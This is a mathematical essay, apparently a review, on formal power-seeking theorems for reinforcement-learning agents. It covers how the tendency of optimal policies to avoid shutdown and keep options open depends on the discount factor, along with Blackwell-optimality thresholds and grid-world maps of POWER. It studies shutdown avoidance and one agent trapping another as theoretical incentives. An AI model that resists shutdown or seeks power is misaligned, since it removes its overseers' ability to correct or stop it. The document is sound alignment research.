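The count in the six-state world was at least three to one, but the corollary guarantees only that avoiding shutdown is at least as common as accepting it. The 2021 paper left open whether more symmetry makes the tendency stronger. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that it does. If D contains n separate copies of D′, and swapping D′ with any one of them leaves the others unchanged, then average-optimal policies end up in D rather than D′ at least n times as often as the reverse.

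If the agent can reach k resting places of one kind and at least n × k others, the ratio is at least n to one. In the earlier graph, the dead end is one resting place and A, C and D are three others, so avoiding the dead end is average-optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit. With uniform rewards the exact share is 76.5%, slightly above the bound because the A–B loop is sometimes better than any resting place.

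With many possible outcomes, the bound becomes very lopsided. Turner suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. But the bound counts only how many whole copies of the smaller set of outcomes fit in the larger one, so comparing three resting places with two others gives a ratio of only one to one. He conjectures that a fractional version holds, which would give three to two. Another chapter of the thesis, on work with Prasad Tadepalli, extends the results to some non-optimal ways of making decisions. There too, the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

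### More POWER, but less often optimal

Turner and colleagues show that an action leading to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal, even in the limit γ → 1 with uniformly distributed rewards. In their counterexample, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the action with less POWER is optimal twice as often.

In one world with these numbers, the agent starts by going either straight to a hall that leads to two resting places, or to a lobby, where it can stay or walk on to the same hall. The lobby has three lasting options and a POWER of 3/4, and the hall has two and a POWER of 2/3. When γ is below 1, the agent should go to the lobby only if the lobby's own reward is higher than the discounted average it could get by going straight to the hall, because otherwise the visit only delays something better. As γ approaches 1, this means the lobby must be the best of the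 three resting places, which is true for 1/3 of reward functions. Going straight to the hall is optimal for the other 2/3.

The detour through the lobby doesn't lower the average reward, and every option is still available afterwards, so going to the lobby is average-optimal for every reward function. Going straight to the hall is average-optimal for only 2/3 of them. At γ = 0.99, however, going to the lobby is optimal for just 33.5% of reward functions. So the action that is optimal for more reward functions under average reward is optimal for fewer at any γ close to 1.

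This happens because policies that reach the same lasting outcome by different routes have the same average reward. An agent with γ slightly below 1 still prefers the better route. Theorem 6.13 avoids this problem by comparing where policies end up instead of their first actions.

### What carries over to discount factors below one

POWER is continuous in γ, so any strict advantage at γ = 1 also holds for every γ close enough to 1. An orbit has finitely many members, so one threshold works for all the strict inequalities in it. But the gap in POWER can be arbitrarily small, so the threshold can differ between orbits, and no single threshold works for every reward function.

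The published paper proves less about which policies are optimal. Theorem 6.13 and corollary 6.14 concern average-optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave for future work how these relate to policies that are optimal at γ near 1. Lemma F.147 in Turner's thesis supplies part of that link. It concerns optimality probability, the probability that a given set of policies contains an optimal one for a randomly chosen reward function. If the distribution over reward functions is continuous, which rules out putting all the probability on one reward function, then optimality probability changes continuously with γ from 0 to 1.

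The probability cannot jump at any value of γ. A jump would require the optimal policy to change at exactly that value for a positive share of reward functions. That change requires two policies with different visit distributions to have equal value at that γ. Such a tie is a linear equation in the rewards, and a random reward function satisfies it with probability zero.

At γ = 1 the lemma uses the limit of the probabilities as γ approaches 1, which is the probability of being Blackwell-optimal. This can differ from the probability of being average-optimal, as the lobby shows. For final outcomes, however, the two probabilities are equal when the distribution is continuous, because a Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest average reward and two different RSDs have the same average reward with probability zero. Policies that are optimal near γ = 1 therefore end up in the same RSD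 as the average-optimal ones. If theorem 6.13 gives a strict inequality for such a distribution, the inequality also holds for that distribution at every γ close enough to 1. In the six-state world with uniform rewards, for example, going to the hall is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/4, which is 72.5% at γ = 0.9, 74.75% at 0.99 and 75% in the limit.

This argument doesn't cover weak inequalities. Suppose one branch of a fork passes through P and then stays in Q, while the other goes straight to U and stays there. At γ = 1, the two branches are equally likely to be optimal, so the branch to Q is at least as likely to be optimal as the branch to U. Now suppose each reward has probability x² of being below x, which makes high rewards more common than low ones. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, the branch to U is then optimal with probability 1/2 + γ(1−γ)/9, which is 51% at γ = 0.9, so the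 weak inequality no longer holds.

It also doesn't cover single reward functions, which the published theorems do include. Suppose one state of the six-state world gives 0 and the other five give 1. Under average reward, the hall is better than Off when Off gives 0, and the two tie in the other five cases. With γ below 1, one of those ties breaks. Off is better when the hall gives 0, because the agent avoids a step without reward, so the hall and Off are now each better in one case. A later appendix of the thesis announces further results on power-seeking at discount factors very close to 1.

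### How the claim changed between versions

Turner and colleagues revised the paper several times, so people who cite it for a claim about γ may have different theorems in mind.

| Version | Reward functions covered | Discount factor in the main claim about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Third | Independent rewards with the same distribution in every state | No discounting ("farsighted" agents) |
| Sixth | The same | Close enough to 1 |
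| Published | Any reward function, compared with its permutations | Average reward, with no discounting |

The claim in the sixth version is that optimal policies tend to steer towards states with access to more RSDs once γ is close enough to 1. The proof first covers the limit, using Blackwell-optimal policies, and then extends the result to γ near 1 by continuity. The example is an 11-state grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which the agent can stay in any state and one state stands for shutdown. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best place to stay, so 10/11 of reward functions have Blackwell-optimal policies that avoid shutdown. With 50 such states, the fraction would be 49/50.

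The published version drops the assumption of independent rewards, which was the easiest part to criticize because nobody thinks designers draw a random number for each state. But the optimal policy for a single reward function can change abruptly at particular values of γ, so there is no continuity to rely on. Turner and colleagues moved to average reward, which let them make a claim about every reward function, but that claim no longer applies directly to an agent with γ = 0.99 or 0.999. None of the three versions shows that the tendency strengthens steadily as γ rises towards 1.

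### Are all permutations equally likely?

A count of permutations can predict an agent's behavior only if we also know something about which permutation the agent will have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that permutations need not be equally likely in practice. Designers don't choose reward functions at random from these permutations, many of which are strange. For example, permuting the states in a reward for making coffee gives reward functions that favor standing in a particular corridor or being switched off.

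The paper replies that designers usually do try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find a permutation that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. This suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorems. Suppose the ratio against shutdown is n to one, and designers are at most c times as likely to choose any particular permutation as they would be if they chose at random. Then they choose one for which shutdown is strictly better with probability at most c/(n+1). If n is a million and c is a thousand, that is about 0.1%. But designers who deliberately write one particular reward function choose it with certainty, so c is as large as the orbit and the bound is useless. A designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown can give the shutdown state a high reward, however few permutations favor shutdown.

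The sixth version also cites a bound on the loss from small mistakes to support the view that good rewards are hard to specify. If the specified reward is within ε of the intended one in every state, the agent's total loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ). For ε = 0.01, that is 2 at γ = 0.99 and 20 at γ = 0.999. The bound grows only because it adds up more steps. The loss per step is at most 2ε at any γ, so the bound gives no reason to think that a longer horizon makes small mistakes proportionally worse.

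The same version has another argument that applies more directly to ordinary tasks: a deactivated agent can't earn rewards for cleaning a room, creating a vaccine or making coffee. This argument doesn't involve permutations and only needs the reward to depend on the agent continuing to work. Under average reward, though, the reward also has to keep coming. An agent that earns something for every cup of coffee has a higher average if it avoids shutdown, but an agent that earns a single reward for a single cup has an average of 0 whatever it does. Accepting shutdown is then also average-optimal, so any incentive to resist it, as in Russell's coffee example, has to come from a discount factor below 1.

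## Does the tendency grow steadily as the discount factor rises?

In some worlds the tendency grows steadily as the discount factor γ rises, but no theorem guarantees this, and in small examples it can stay flat, weaken, or rise and then fall. The answer also depends on whether "the tendency" means how much more POWER one option leads to than another, or the share of reward functions for which the option with more POWER is optimal. These two quantities can move in opposite directions as γ rises.

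### A case of steady growth

Suppose an agent chooses between a terminal state called Off and a path. The path passes through ℓ states where the agent has no choice, then lets it pick one of n terminal states. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With ℓ = 1 and n = 3, this is the six-state world from the previous section.

Off gives the same reward, t, at every step, so its discounted average from the next step on is t at any γ. If the forced states have rewards r₁ to r_ℓ and the final states have rewards x₁ to x_n, the discounted average along the path is

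$$Y = (1-\gamma)\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\gamma^{i-1} r_i + \gamma^{\ell}\max(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

The path is optimal when Y is greater than t. Because t is uniform, the chance that it falls below any given number between 0 and 1 is that number itself, so the probability that the path is optimal is just the mean of Y. Each forced state averages 1/2 and the best of n final states averages n/(n+1), which gives

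$$\mathbb{P}(\text{path is optimal}) = \frac12 + \gamma^{\ell}\,\frac{n-1}{2(n+1)}$$

No paper cited here states this formula, but Turner's thesis contains the case ℓ = 1, n = 2. In that case, the routes to the two final states are each optimal with probability (3+γ)/12, and their sum, (3+γ)/6, matches the formula.

| Forced states (ℓ) | Final choices (n) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ → 1 |
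|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.650 | 0.665 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.860 | 0.896 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.639 | 0.862 | 0.896 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.500 | 0.646 | 0.862 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 999 | 0.500 | 0.683 | 0.951 | 0.999 |

The probability rises with γ whenever there are at least two final choices. Making both the path and the effective horizon ten times longer leaves the probability almost unchanged, so 10 forced states at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.999 both give 0.862. Adding final states can't make up for the delay, because the probability for a path of ℓ states stays below (1+γ^ℓ)/2 however many final states there are. That limit is 0.683 for a path of 100 states at γ = 0.99.

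The POWER gap grows with γ only if the path has at least two forced states. One step along the path, the agent has γ^(ℓ−1)(n−1)/(2(n+1)) more POWER than it would have in Off. With only one forced state, the agent is by then next to all the final states, so the gap is the same at every γ. In the first row of the table, the POWER gap is therefore fixed at 1/6, while the share of reward functions that favour the path rises from 1/2 at γ = 0 to 2/3 as γ approaches 1.

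### The same world with different rewards

The steady growth depends on the rewards being uniformly distributed. If each reward instead has probability x² of being below x, high rewards are more common than low ones. The probability that the path with 100 forced states and nine final choices is optimal is then the mean of Y², which falls before it rises as the discount factor increases.

| Distribution of each reward | γ → 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ → 1 |
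|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.646 | 0.862 | 0.900 |
| High rewards more common | 0.500 | 0.463 | 0.447 | 0.593 | 0.850 | 0.900 |

The dip comes from averaging. At γ = 0.9, the agent on the path collects many forced rewards and hardly anything from the final choice, so it gets close to the mean reward, 2/3. The median reward in this distribution is about 0.71, so a single state like Off has a reward above the mean more than half the time. The final choice starts to matter only when the effective horizon is about as long as the path.

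Turner gives an example of a world where the tendency appears at intermediate discount factors and disappears at both ends of the range. With uniformly distributed rewards, two actions are equally likely to be optimal. With the x² distribution, one of them is optimal with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20, which is 50% at γ = 0 and γ = 1 and peaks at 53.75% at γ = 0.5. He uses the example to prove that a map of states and transitions isn't always enough to determine which action is more likely to be optimal, even if every state's reward comes from the same distribution.

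### Why the optimal policy has to change with γ

In the world with one forced state, the hall, followed by a choice of two final states, half of all reward functions favour the hall when γ is close to 0, because the agent compares only the hall's own reward with Off's. When γ is close to 1, two-thirds favour the hall, because the agent compares Off with the better of the two final states. The optimal action must therefore change for some reward functions as γ rises.

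As γ goes from 0 to 1, a quarter of reward functions switch from Off to the hall, because the hall is worse than Off but leads to a final state that is better. One-twelfth switch the other way, because the hall is better than Off but both final states are worse. The other two-thirds never switch. The net change is 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6, which is the hall's advantage as γ approaches 1. So even where the overall tendency grows steadily, a longer horizon makes some agents give up their options sooner.

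Turner proves a more general result in proposition F.170. He says that *instrumental convergence* exists at a state if two actions there have different probabilities of being optimal at some γ. Suppose that

- transitions are deterministic,
- rewards come independently from one continuous distribution, and
- every available visit distribution is non-dominated, meaning it is the only best choice for some reward function at some γ.

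Then, if instrumental convergence exists at any γ, some visit distribution's probability of being optimal must vary with γ. The proof starts from γ = 0, where the agent goes to the next state with the highest reward. Each next state is equally likely to be that one, so all actions are equally likely to be optimal. If their probabilities are unequal at some other γ, at least one must have changed. It follows that, under the same assumptions, if no reward function's optimal policy ever changes with γ, all actions are equally likely to be optimal (Proposition F.173).

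The result requires deterministic transitions. Suppose one action leads to state 1, another leads to state 2 or 3 with equal probability, and a third leads to state 3, with all three states terminal. Under uniform rewards, the actions are optimal with probabilities 5/12, 1/4 and 1/3 at every γ, because the agent stays wherever it lands. The random action is the least likely to be optimal, since it can beat going to state 3 only if state 2 has a higher reward than state 3.

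The result that the tendency changes with γ also requires continuous rewards. Suppose each reward in the hall example is a coin flip between 0 and 1, and tied policies split the probability equally. For any given set of rewards, the same policies are then optimal at every γ between 0 and 1. Off therefore always has probability 10/24, and each of the two routes through the hall has 7/24, for a total of 14/24.

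Turner calls the remaining assumption strong. It fails in any world where the agent can stay in either of two neighbouring states, because alternating between them is dominated. He conjectures, but doesn't prove, that both results hold in deterministic worlds without this assumption.

Turner shows that, for a single reward function, any two visit distributions can switch order by value at most 2|S|−1 times as γ goes from 0 to 1, where |S| is the number of states. He conjectures that the limit is |S|−1.

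### Reversals in the order of states

POWER can rank two states in opposite orders at low and high γ. For example, from state A, the agent can move to any of ten states, all of which lead to the same terminal state. From state B, it can move to only one state, but from there it can choose between two terminal states. A has more POWER at low γ because it offers more choice at the next step, but that choice lasts only one step, so B has more POWER at high γ.

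Turner's thesis has a formula that covers both. He calls a state *time-uniform* if, at each future step, all the states the agent could be in have the same next states, or are all terminal. An agent in such a state never has to give up a good option later to get a good one now, so it can take the best available state at every step. POWER is then a weighted average over steps:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{highest of } k_t \text{ rewards}]$$

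Here k_t is the number of states the agent could be in after t steps. With uniform rewards, this gives

$$\mathrm{POWER}(A,\gamma) = \tfrac{10}{11}(1-\gamma) + \tfrac12\gamma, \qquad \mathrm{POWER}(B,\gamma) = \tfrac12(1-\gamma) + \tfrac23\gamma$$

| | γ → 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER of A | 0.909 | 0.705 | 0.541 | 0.504 | 0.500 |
| POWER of B | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.650 | 0.665 | 0.667 |

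A and B have equal POWER at γ = 27/38, about 0.71. With the same world and distribution of rewards, an agent that moves from a fork to A rather than B seeks POWER if γ is 0.70 and gives it up if γ is 0.72.

Near γ = 0, A has more POWER than B because it has more next states (lemma F.191 in the thesis). At γ = 1, B has more POWER because it gives access to more resting places (proposition 6.12 in the published paper). POWER is continuous in γ, so the two curves have to cross somewhere in between. The same thing happens in any world where the state with more immediate choice has less lasting choice.

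The share of reward functions that favour A also changes direction as γ increases. When γ is close to 0, an agent at the fork compares only the rewards of A and B, so each is optimal for about half of the reward functions. For small γ, A's share is about 1/2 + 0.41γ, and it is close to 60% at γ = 0.5. It then falls to 1/3 as γ approaches 1.

A state's POWER can also peak at an intermediate discount factor. In another of Turner's examples, the agent goes round a loop of five steps and picks from one, three, two, one and one states in turn. The starting state's POWER is 0.500 when γ is close to 0, rises to about 0.593 at γ = 0.7 and falls to 0.583 at γ = 1. At the peak, γ is high enough to give weight to the steps with several states to pick from, but low enough to discount the later steps with only one.

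Turner also states that the order of states by POWER stops changing once γ is close enough to 1 (proposition F.192). His proof relies on POWER being Lipschitz continuous in γ. Lipschitz continuity isn't quite enough, because a Lipschitz function can still cross zero infinitely often, as (1−γ)² sin(1/(1−γ)) does when γ approaches 1. The claim holds if the distribution contains only finitely many reward functions, since POWER is then made up of finitely many ratios of polynomials, and two different ratios of polynomials can be equal at only finitely many points. He only conjectures the corresponding claim for the probability of being optimal.

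*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more generally that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. A and B are a simple example, if we count how much the agent cares about the future as part of its goals. The paper adds that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. In a roughly parallel result from the formal theory, a state from which the agent can reach every state in one step, and stay in any of them, has the highest possible POWER at every γ.

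### Worlds where every move is reversible

If the agent can always go back, differences in POWER disappear as γ approaches 1, since neighbouring states differ by at most the range of rewards times 1−γ. The agent's position still matters, but POWER is a normalised average, and the total reward at stake grows with the effective horizon. Turner shows that before normalisation, the optimal values of two neighbouring states differ on average by no more than the range of rewards, at any γ below 1. An agent that starts one step further from a goal loses at most about one step of reward, whether its effective horizon is ten steps or ten thousand, but with a longer horizon that loss is a smaller share of the reward it can collect.

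Behaviour doesn't have to become more even as the discount factor rises, either. Suppose there are five rooms in a row, and the agent starts in room 2. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring room. Rewards are independent and uniform.

As γ rises from near 0 to near 1, the tendency to move towards the larger part of this world either nearly doubles or disappears, depending on the measure. When γ is close to 0, the agent compares rooms 1, 2 and 3, so moving right is optimal for 1/3 of reward functions. When γ is close to 1, it goes to the best of the five rooms and stays there, and that room is to the right for 3/5 of reward functions. But the POWER gap between room 3 and room 1 falls from 1/12 to 0 over the same range.

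Each room's own POWER does rise steadily here. If the agent can stay put in every state, no state's POWER can fall as γ rises. An agent with γ = 0.99 can follow the best policy for an agent with γ = 0.9 at a slower pace, staying where it is with probability 10/11 at each step and making the policy's move otherwise. The slower pace exactly offsets the longer horizon, so both agents spend the same discounted share of their time in each state and get the same average reward. The agent with γ = 0.99 may do better with a different policy, but it never has to do worse. The same argument works for any two discount factors γ < γ′, with a probability of (γ′−γ)/(γ′(1−γ)) of staying put. It fails if there is a state where the agent can't stay, as in the two-state loop with one resting place, where POWER falls from 2/3 to 7/12.

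A longer horizon also limits how much POWER the agent can gain by moving. If every reward has mean μ and the agent can move from s to s′ with certainty, the definition of POWER implies

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s',\gamma) - \mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) \le (1-\gamma)\,\big(\mathrm{POWER}(s',\gamma) - \mu\big)$$

With uniform rewards, a single move can therefore raise POWER by at most 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Losses have no similar limit. For example, an agent next to 99 resting places and a dead end has a POWER of 0.99, which drops to 0.5 at any γ if the agent steps into the dead end. At high γ, actions that seek POWER differ from other actions mainly in that they avoid losing it.

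Turner uses this contrast in *attainable utility preservation*, a method that penalises an agent for actions that change how well it could pursue a set of other goals. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average change in optimal value from a reversible one-step move is always below 1. For moves in general, the bound is 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. The method therefore penalises ordinary movement very little at any horizon, while the largest possible penalty for an irreversible step grows with γ.

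### When seeking POWER is a detour

In the lobby example from the previous section, the agent can go straight to a hall that leads to two resting places, or to a lobby where it can stay or walk on to the same hall. The lobby has more POWER but is optimal less often. With uniform rewards, we can calculate both quantities at every γ.

Going to the lobby is optimal only if the lobby's reward, u, is higher than V, the discounted average the agent would get by going straight to the hall. V has mean 1/2 + γ/6, so the lobby is optimal with probability 1/2 − γ/6. From the lobby, the agent gets the larger of u and V, which averages 2/3 + γ²/12. The hall's POWER is 2/3 at every γ.

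| | γ → 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby's POWER minus hall's POWER | 0 | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.082 | 0.083 |
| Share of reward functions that favour the lobby | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.350 | 0.335 | 0.333 |

As γ rises, the lobby's POWER advantage keeps growing, but the lobby is optimal for a steadily smaller share of reward functions. In the five rooms, by contrast, the POWER gap shrank and the share grew.

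Turner and colleagues explain the disagreement by saying that the probability of being optimal measures something like the median optimal value, while POWER depends on the mean. At γ = 0.99, going to the lobby is better for about a third of reward functions, with an average gain of 0.25 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. For the other two-thirds it wastes a step, with an average loss of about 0.004. So an agent should go to the lobby if it has to choose before learning its reward function, but usually not if it already knows that function.

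The share of reward functions is closer to the right quantity for predicting what a trained agent with a fixed objective will do, although it still depends on which reward functions are likely in practice. POWER better describes what an agent could do if its objective were still open, or how much it could do from a position it happened to reach.

### Maps of POWER in grid worlds

These examples have only a few states. In 2022 Edouard Harris, with support from Simon Suo, mapped POWER in larger worlds and published the results on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. His worlds are grids of cells, some with walls, in which the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. He drew reward functions with independent uniform rewards, computed the optimal values for each, and averaged the values across functions.

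On a three-by-three grid, the centre has more POWER than the corners, except at γ = 1. When γ is close to 0, POWER is about 0.833 at the centre, 0.800 at an edge and 0.750 at a corner, because the agent can choose between five, four and three cells respectively. At γ = 1, POWER is 0.9 everywhere, because the agent can reach the best of the nine cells from any of them.

In the maze, Harris found that at γ = 0.01 POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest in dead ends, and was about the same at every junction. At γ = 0.99 it was concentrated in a few cells near the middle. He compares two junctions with the same number of immediate moves. From the first, the agent needs at least ten steps to reach the bottom right of the maze, while from the second it can reach any cell within seven. An agent with γ = 0.01 has about the same POWER at both, but an agent with γ = 0.99 has more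 at the second. An irregularly shaped grid of 220 cells gave the same contrast between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, and an animation that sweeps γ from 0.01 to 0.99 shows the pattern shifting from local junctions towards the centre.

"Concentrated" describes only the relative pattern of POWER. Harris notes that the colours in the animation run from the lowest to the highest POWER within each frame, so the maps don't show the size of the differences. Every move in these grids is reversible, so the bound on neighbouring states applies. At γ = 0.99, every cell in the maze must have POWER within 0.07 of that of a junction that is at most seven steps from any cell. Near γ = 0, a dead end and a three-way junction differ by 0.133. The central cells stand out more clearly on the far-sighted map partly because the colour scale is stretched.

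Small gaps also make sampling error more important. A bound in Turner's thesis implies that about 74,000 random reward functions are enough to estimate one cell's POWER to within 0.005 with 95% confidence. Comparing cells takes fewer if every cell uses the same reward functions, because the values of neighbouring cells differ by at most 1−γ under the same reward function.

Absolute POWER doesn't always increase with the planning horizon, and the two-state loop is a counterexample. Harris says in a footnote that it always does, because a far-sighted agent can consider more options. That is true in his grids, where the agent can always stay put.

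He also suggests that the concentration of POWER hints at competition between far-sighted agents, since they would value the same few cells, but adds that single-agent experiments can't settle this. Because of the bound, the hint is weaker than the maps make it look. If another agent occupies the centre, an agent with γ = 0.99 that settles for the cell next to it loses at most 0.01 of POWER, provided it can still move around freely.

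The consequences are more serious if one agent can trap another, because the trapped agent can no longer reverse its moves. In a reply to a reader, Harris describes a later experiment with two agents. Once they were far-sighted enough, one gained from having the option to shut the other into a dead-end corridor. To use that option, the first agent had to stand at the mouth of the corridor and give up some of its own freedom, and its POWER was higher when it kept its own options open.

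## How close to one must the discount factor be?

Some results on power-seeking hold only when γ is "close enough to 1". For any given reward function in a finite world, there is a threshold below 1 above which raising γ never changes which policies are optimal. This threshold depends on the world and the reward function, and it can exceed 0.999 in a world with only eleven states.

### Why the optimal policy stops changing

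David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite world has at least one Blackwell-optimal policy, meaning one that stays optimal at every γ above some threshold. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, by Julien Grand-Clément and Marek Petrik, sets out the reason. A policy's values satisfy

$$v = r + \gamma P v$$

where r lists the rewards the policy collects in each state and P its transition probabilities. Solving these linear equations gives each state's value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero at every γ or zero at only finitely many. A finite world has finitely many policies that fix one action per state. There is therefore a last γ below 1 at which any two of them swap places, and above it the order can't change.

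The polynomials also limit how many times two policies can swap order as γ changes. With |S| states, the numerator of the difference between their values has degree at most 2|S|−1. One of its roots is always γ = 1, so at most 2|S|−2 swaps can happen below 1. Turner's limit of 2|S|−1 for a pair of visit distributions is consistent with this and slightly improves on an older bound by Steven Lippman.

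Within that limit, the swaps can happen at any discount factors. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that for any even number k of chosen discount factors, there is a world of k+2 states in which two policies swap at exactly those values. One policy takes a reward of 1 and stops. The other passes through a line of states, with rewards set so that its total, a polynomial in γ, equals 1 at each chosen value. Finding the same optimal policy at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 therefore doesn't prove that it stays optimal as γ gets closer to 1.

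Another of their examples has three actions. Action a gives 1 at once, b gives 6 after one step and −8 after two, and c gives 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two. The actions are worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9. Action b is best between γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2, and a is best everywhere else. But at γ = 3/4, c is also worth 1, so a program solving the problem there might return c, which is optimal at no other γ. The Blackwell discount factor is the smallest number above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Here it is 3/4 because of the tie with c, although a is optimal from 1/2 onwards.

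*Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs* (Feinberg and He, 2025) calls values of γ such as 1/4 and 1/2 break points and values such as 3/4 touching points. It groups both kinds as irregular points and shows that a finite world has finitely many. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the classical result similarly, with the range of γ split into finitely many segments that each have their own optimal policy. Value iteration, the standard method for computing values, can need an unlimited number of rounds to find an optimal policy as γ approaches some irregular points, and Feinberg and He suggest shifting γ slightly when the method converges slowly.

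### When the ranking by POWER settles

According to Turner's proposition F.192, the order of states by POWER also stops changing above some γ below 1. We can close the gap noted earlier in his proof when rewards are independent and uniform. At each γ, the set of possible reward functions divides into regions, each containing the reward functions for which a particular visit distribution is best. The regions have flat boundaries, and the coordinates of their corners are ratios of polynomials in γ. POWER is then a ratio of polynomials on each of finitely many intervals of γ, so two states can't change order infinitely often as γ approaches 1.

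The discount factor at which the ranking settles gets closer to 1 as the lasting options get further away. In the earlier comparison, state A (ten next states) and state B (a later choice of two resting places) had equal POWER at γ = 0.71. If the agent in B has to pass through ten forced states before the choice, the two are equal at γ = 0.88 instead. With 100 forced states the value is 0.973, and with 1,000 it is 0.9955.

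### Why no threshold covers every reward function

Turner's thesis also has an example in which, for any γ below 1, the optimal policy will still change as γ rises toward 1 if the reward at one state is between γ and 1. A four-state world works this way. From the start, the agent can step to X and stay there, or go through a hall with no reward to Y and stay there. X gives a reward of x per step, where x is less than 1, and Y gives 1. From the next step on, the discounted average reward is x for the first route and γ for the second, so the agent should go to Y exactly when γ is above x.

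However high we set γ, some agents will have an x between γ and 1, so they go to X but would go to Y if γ were higher. If x is uniformly distributed, their share of all agents is 1−γ, or 1% at γ = 0.99. With ℓ empty halls the share is 1−γ^ℓ, so for 100 halls it is 63% at γ = 0.99 and 9.5% at γ = 0.999. The share approaches zero as γ approaches 1, so claims about the probability of being optimal can carry over to γ below 1 even though no single γ is high enough for every reward function. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) accordingly writes the Blackwell threshold as a function of the rewards.

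Tasks that give a single reward at the end work the same way. Suppose a model can answer a question at once and be right with probability p, or reason for ℓ more steps and always be right. Reasoning is better when γ^ℓ is above p. For p = 0.9 and 1,000 extra steps, γ must be above about 0.9999. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Blackwell's argument to the training of reasoning models. In an example from its appendix, when γ is above some threshold between p and 1, the optimal policy is the shortest of the policies that always succeed.

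### How close the threshold can get

Any general bound has to restrict the rewards because, as in the four-state world, the threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1 if two rewards can be arbitrarily close. The usual assumption is that rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, and that all transition probabilities are fractions with the same denominator M. Fractional rewards can be multiplied by a constant to fit this assumption, so rewards of x = 0.9 and 1 become 9 and 10, with W = 10.

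Grand-Clément and Petrik gave a bound on the threshold in 2023 that holds for any finite world of this kind. The threshold and 1 are both roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and a theorem limits how close together two such roots can be. In the four-state world with x = 0.9, the true threshold is 0.9, but the bound guarantees only that the threshold is at least 7 × 10⁻³⁶ below 1. This was still enough to give them a general method for finding average-optimal policies, because linear programming can handle a γ that close to 1 in polynomial time.

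Later bounds are much sharper. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, improved them using several theorems about roots, and covered games between two players as well as single agents. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, found that one of those theorems needed an extra condition, corrected the bounds that relied on it and tightened the rest. They show that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, which roughly halves the degree of the polynomials. For a world with n states, their bound is

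$$\frac{\gamma_{\mathrm{Bw}}}{1-\gamma_{\mathrm{Bw}}} \le 4WM^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor}$$

where γ_Bw is the Blackwell discount factor. For the four-state world the right-hand side is 400, so the threshold is at most 0.9975.

The factor M^(n−1) is there because chance can push the threshold towards 1 exponentially fast. Allamigeon and colleagues prove this with a chain of states, which with fair coins and the signs reversed (they minimise cost) works as follows. The agent can rest at the start for nothing, or pay 1 to try for k heads in a row. Tails at any point sends it back to the start. After k heads, it reaches a place that gives 1 at every step forever. Trying is worthwhile when

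$$\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} > 2^k$$

because the left side is the discounted value of the prize and the chance of winning it on one attempt is 1 in 2^k.

| Heads needed | States | Threshold for γ | Effective horizon at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.667 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.973 | 37 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.99903 | 1,034 |
| 20 | 21 | 0.99999905 | about 1.05 million |

An agent with γ = 0.999 that needs ten heads stays at the start forever. Under average reward, it should keep trying until it wins, because the loss from all the failed attempts is temporary.

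In deterministic worlds, the threshold can't approach 1 this quickly as states are added. Allamigeon and colleagues show that, for a fixed W, the effective horizon needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)) and no faster than exp(c′√n log n), for some constants c and c′. Both bounds grow faster than any power of n. The hard cases are loops where positive and negative rewards almost cancel. The agent can either rest for zero reward or go round the loop. The loop's discounted total reward is a polynomial in γ, and the threshold is that polynomial's largest root below 1.

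### What this means for the power-seeking theorems

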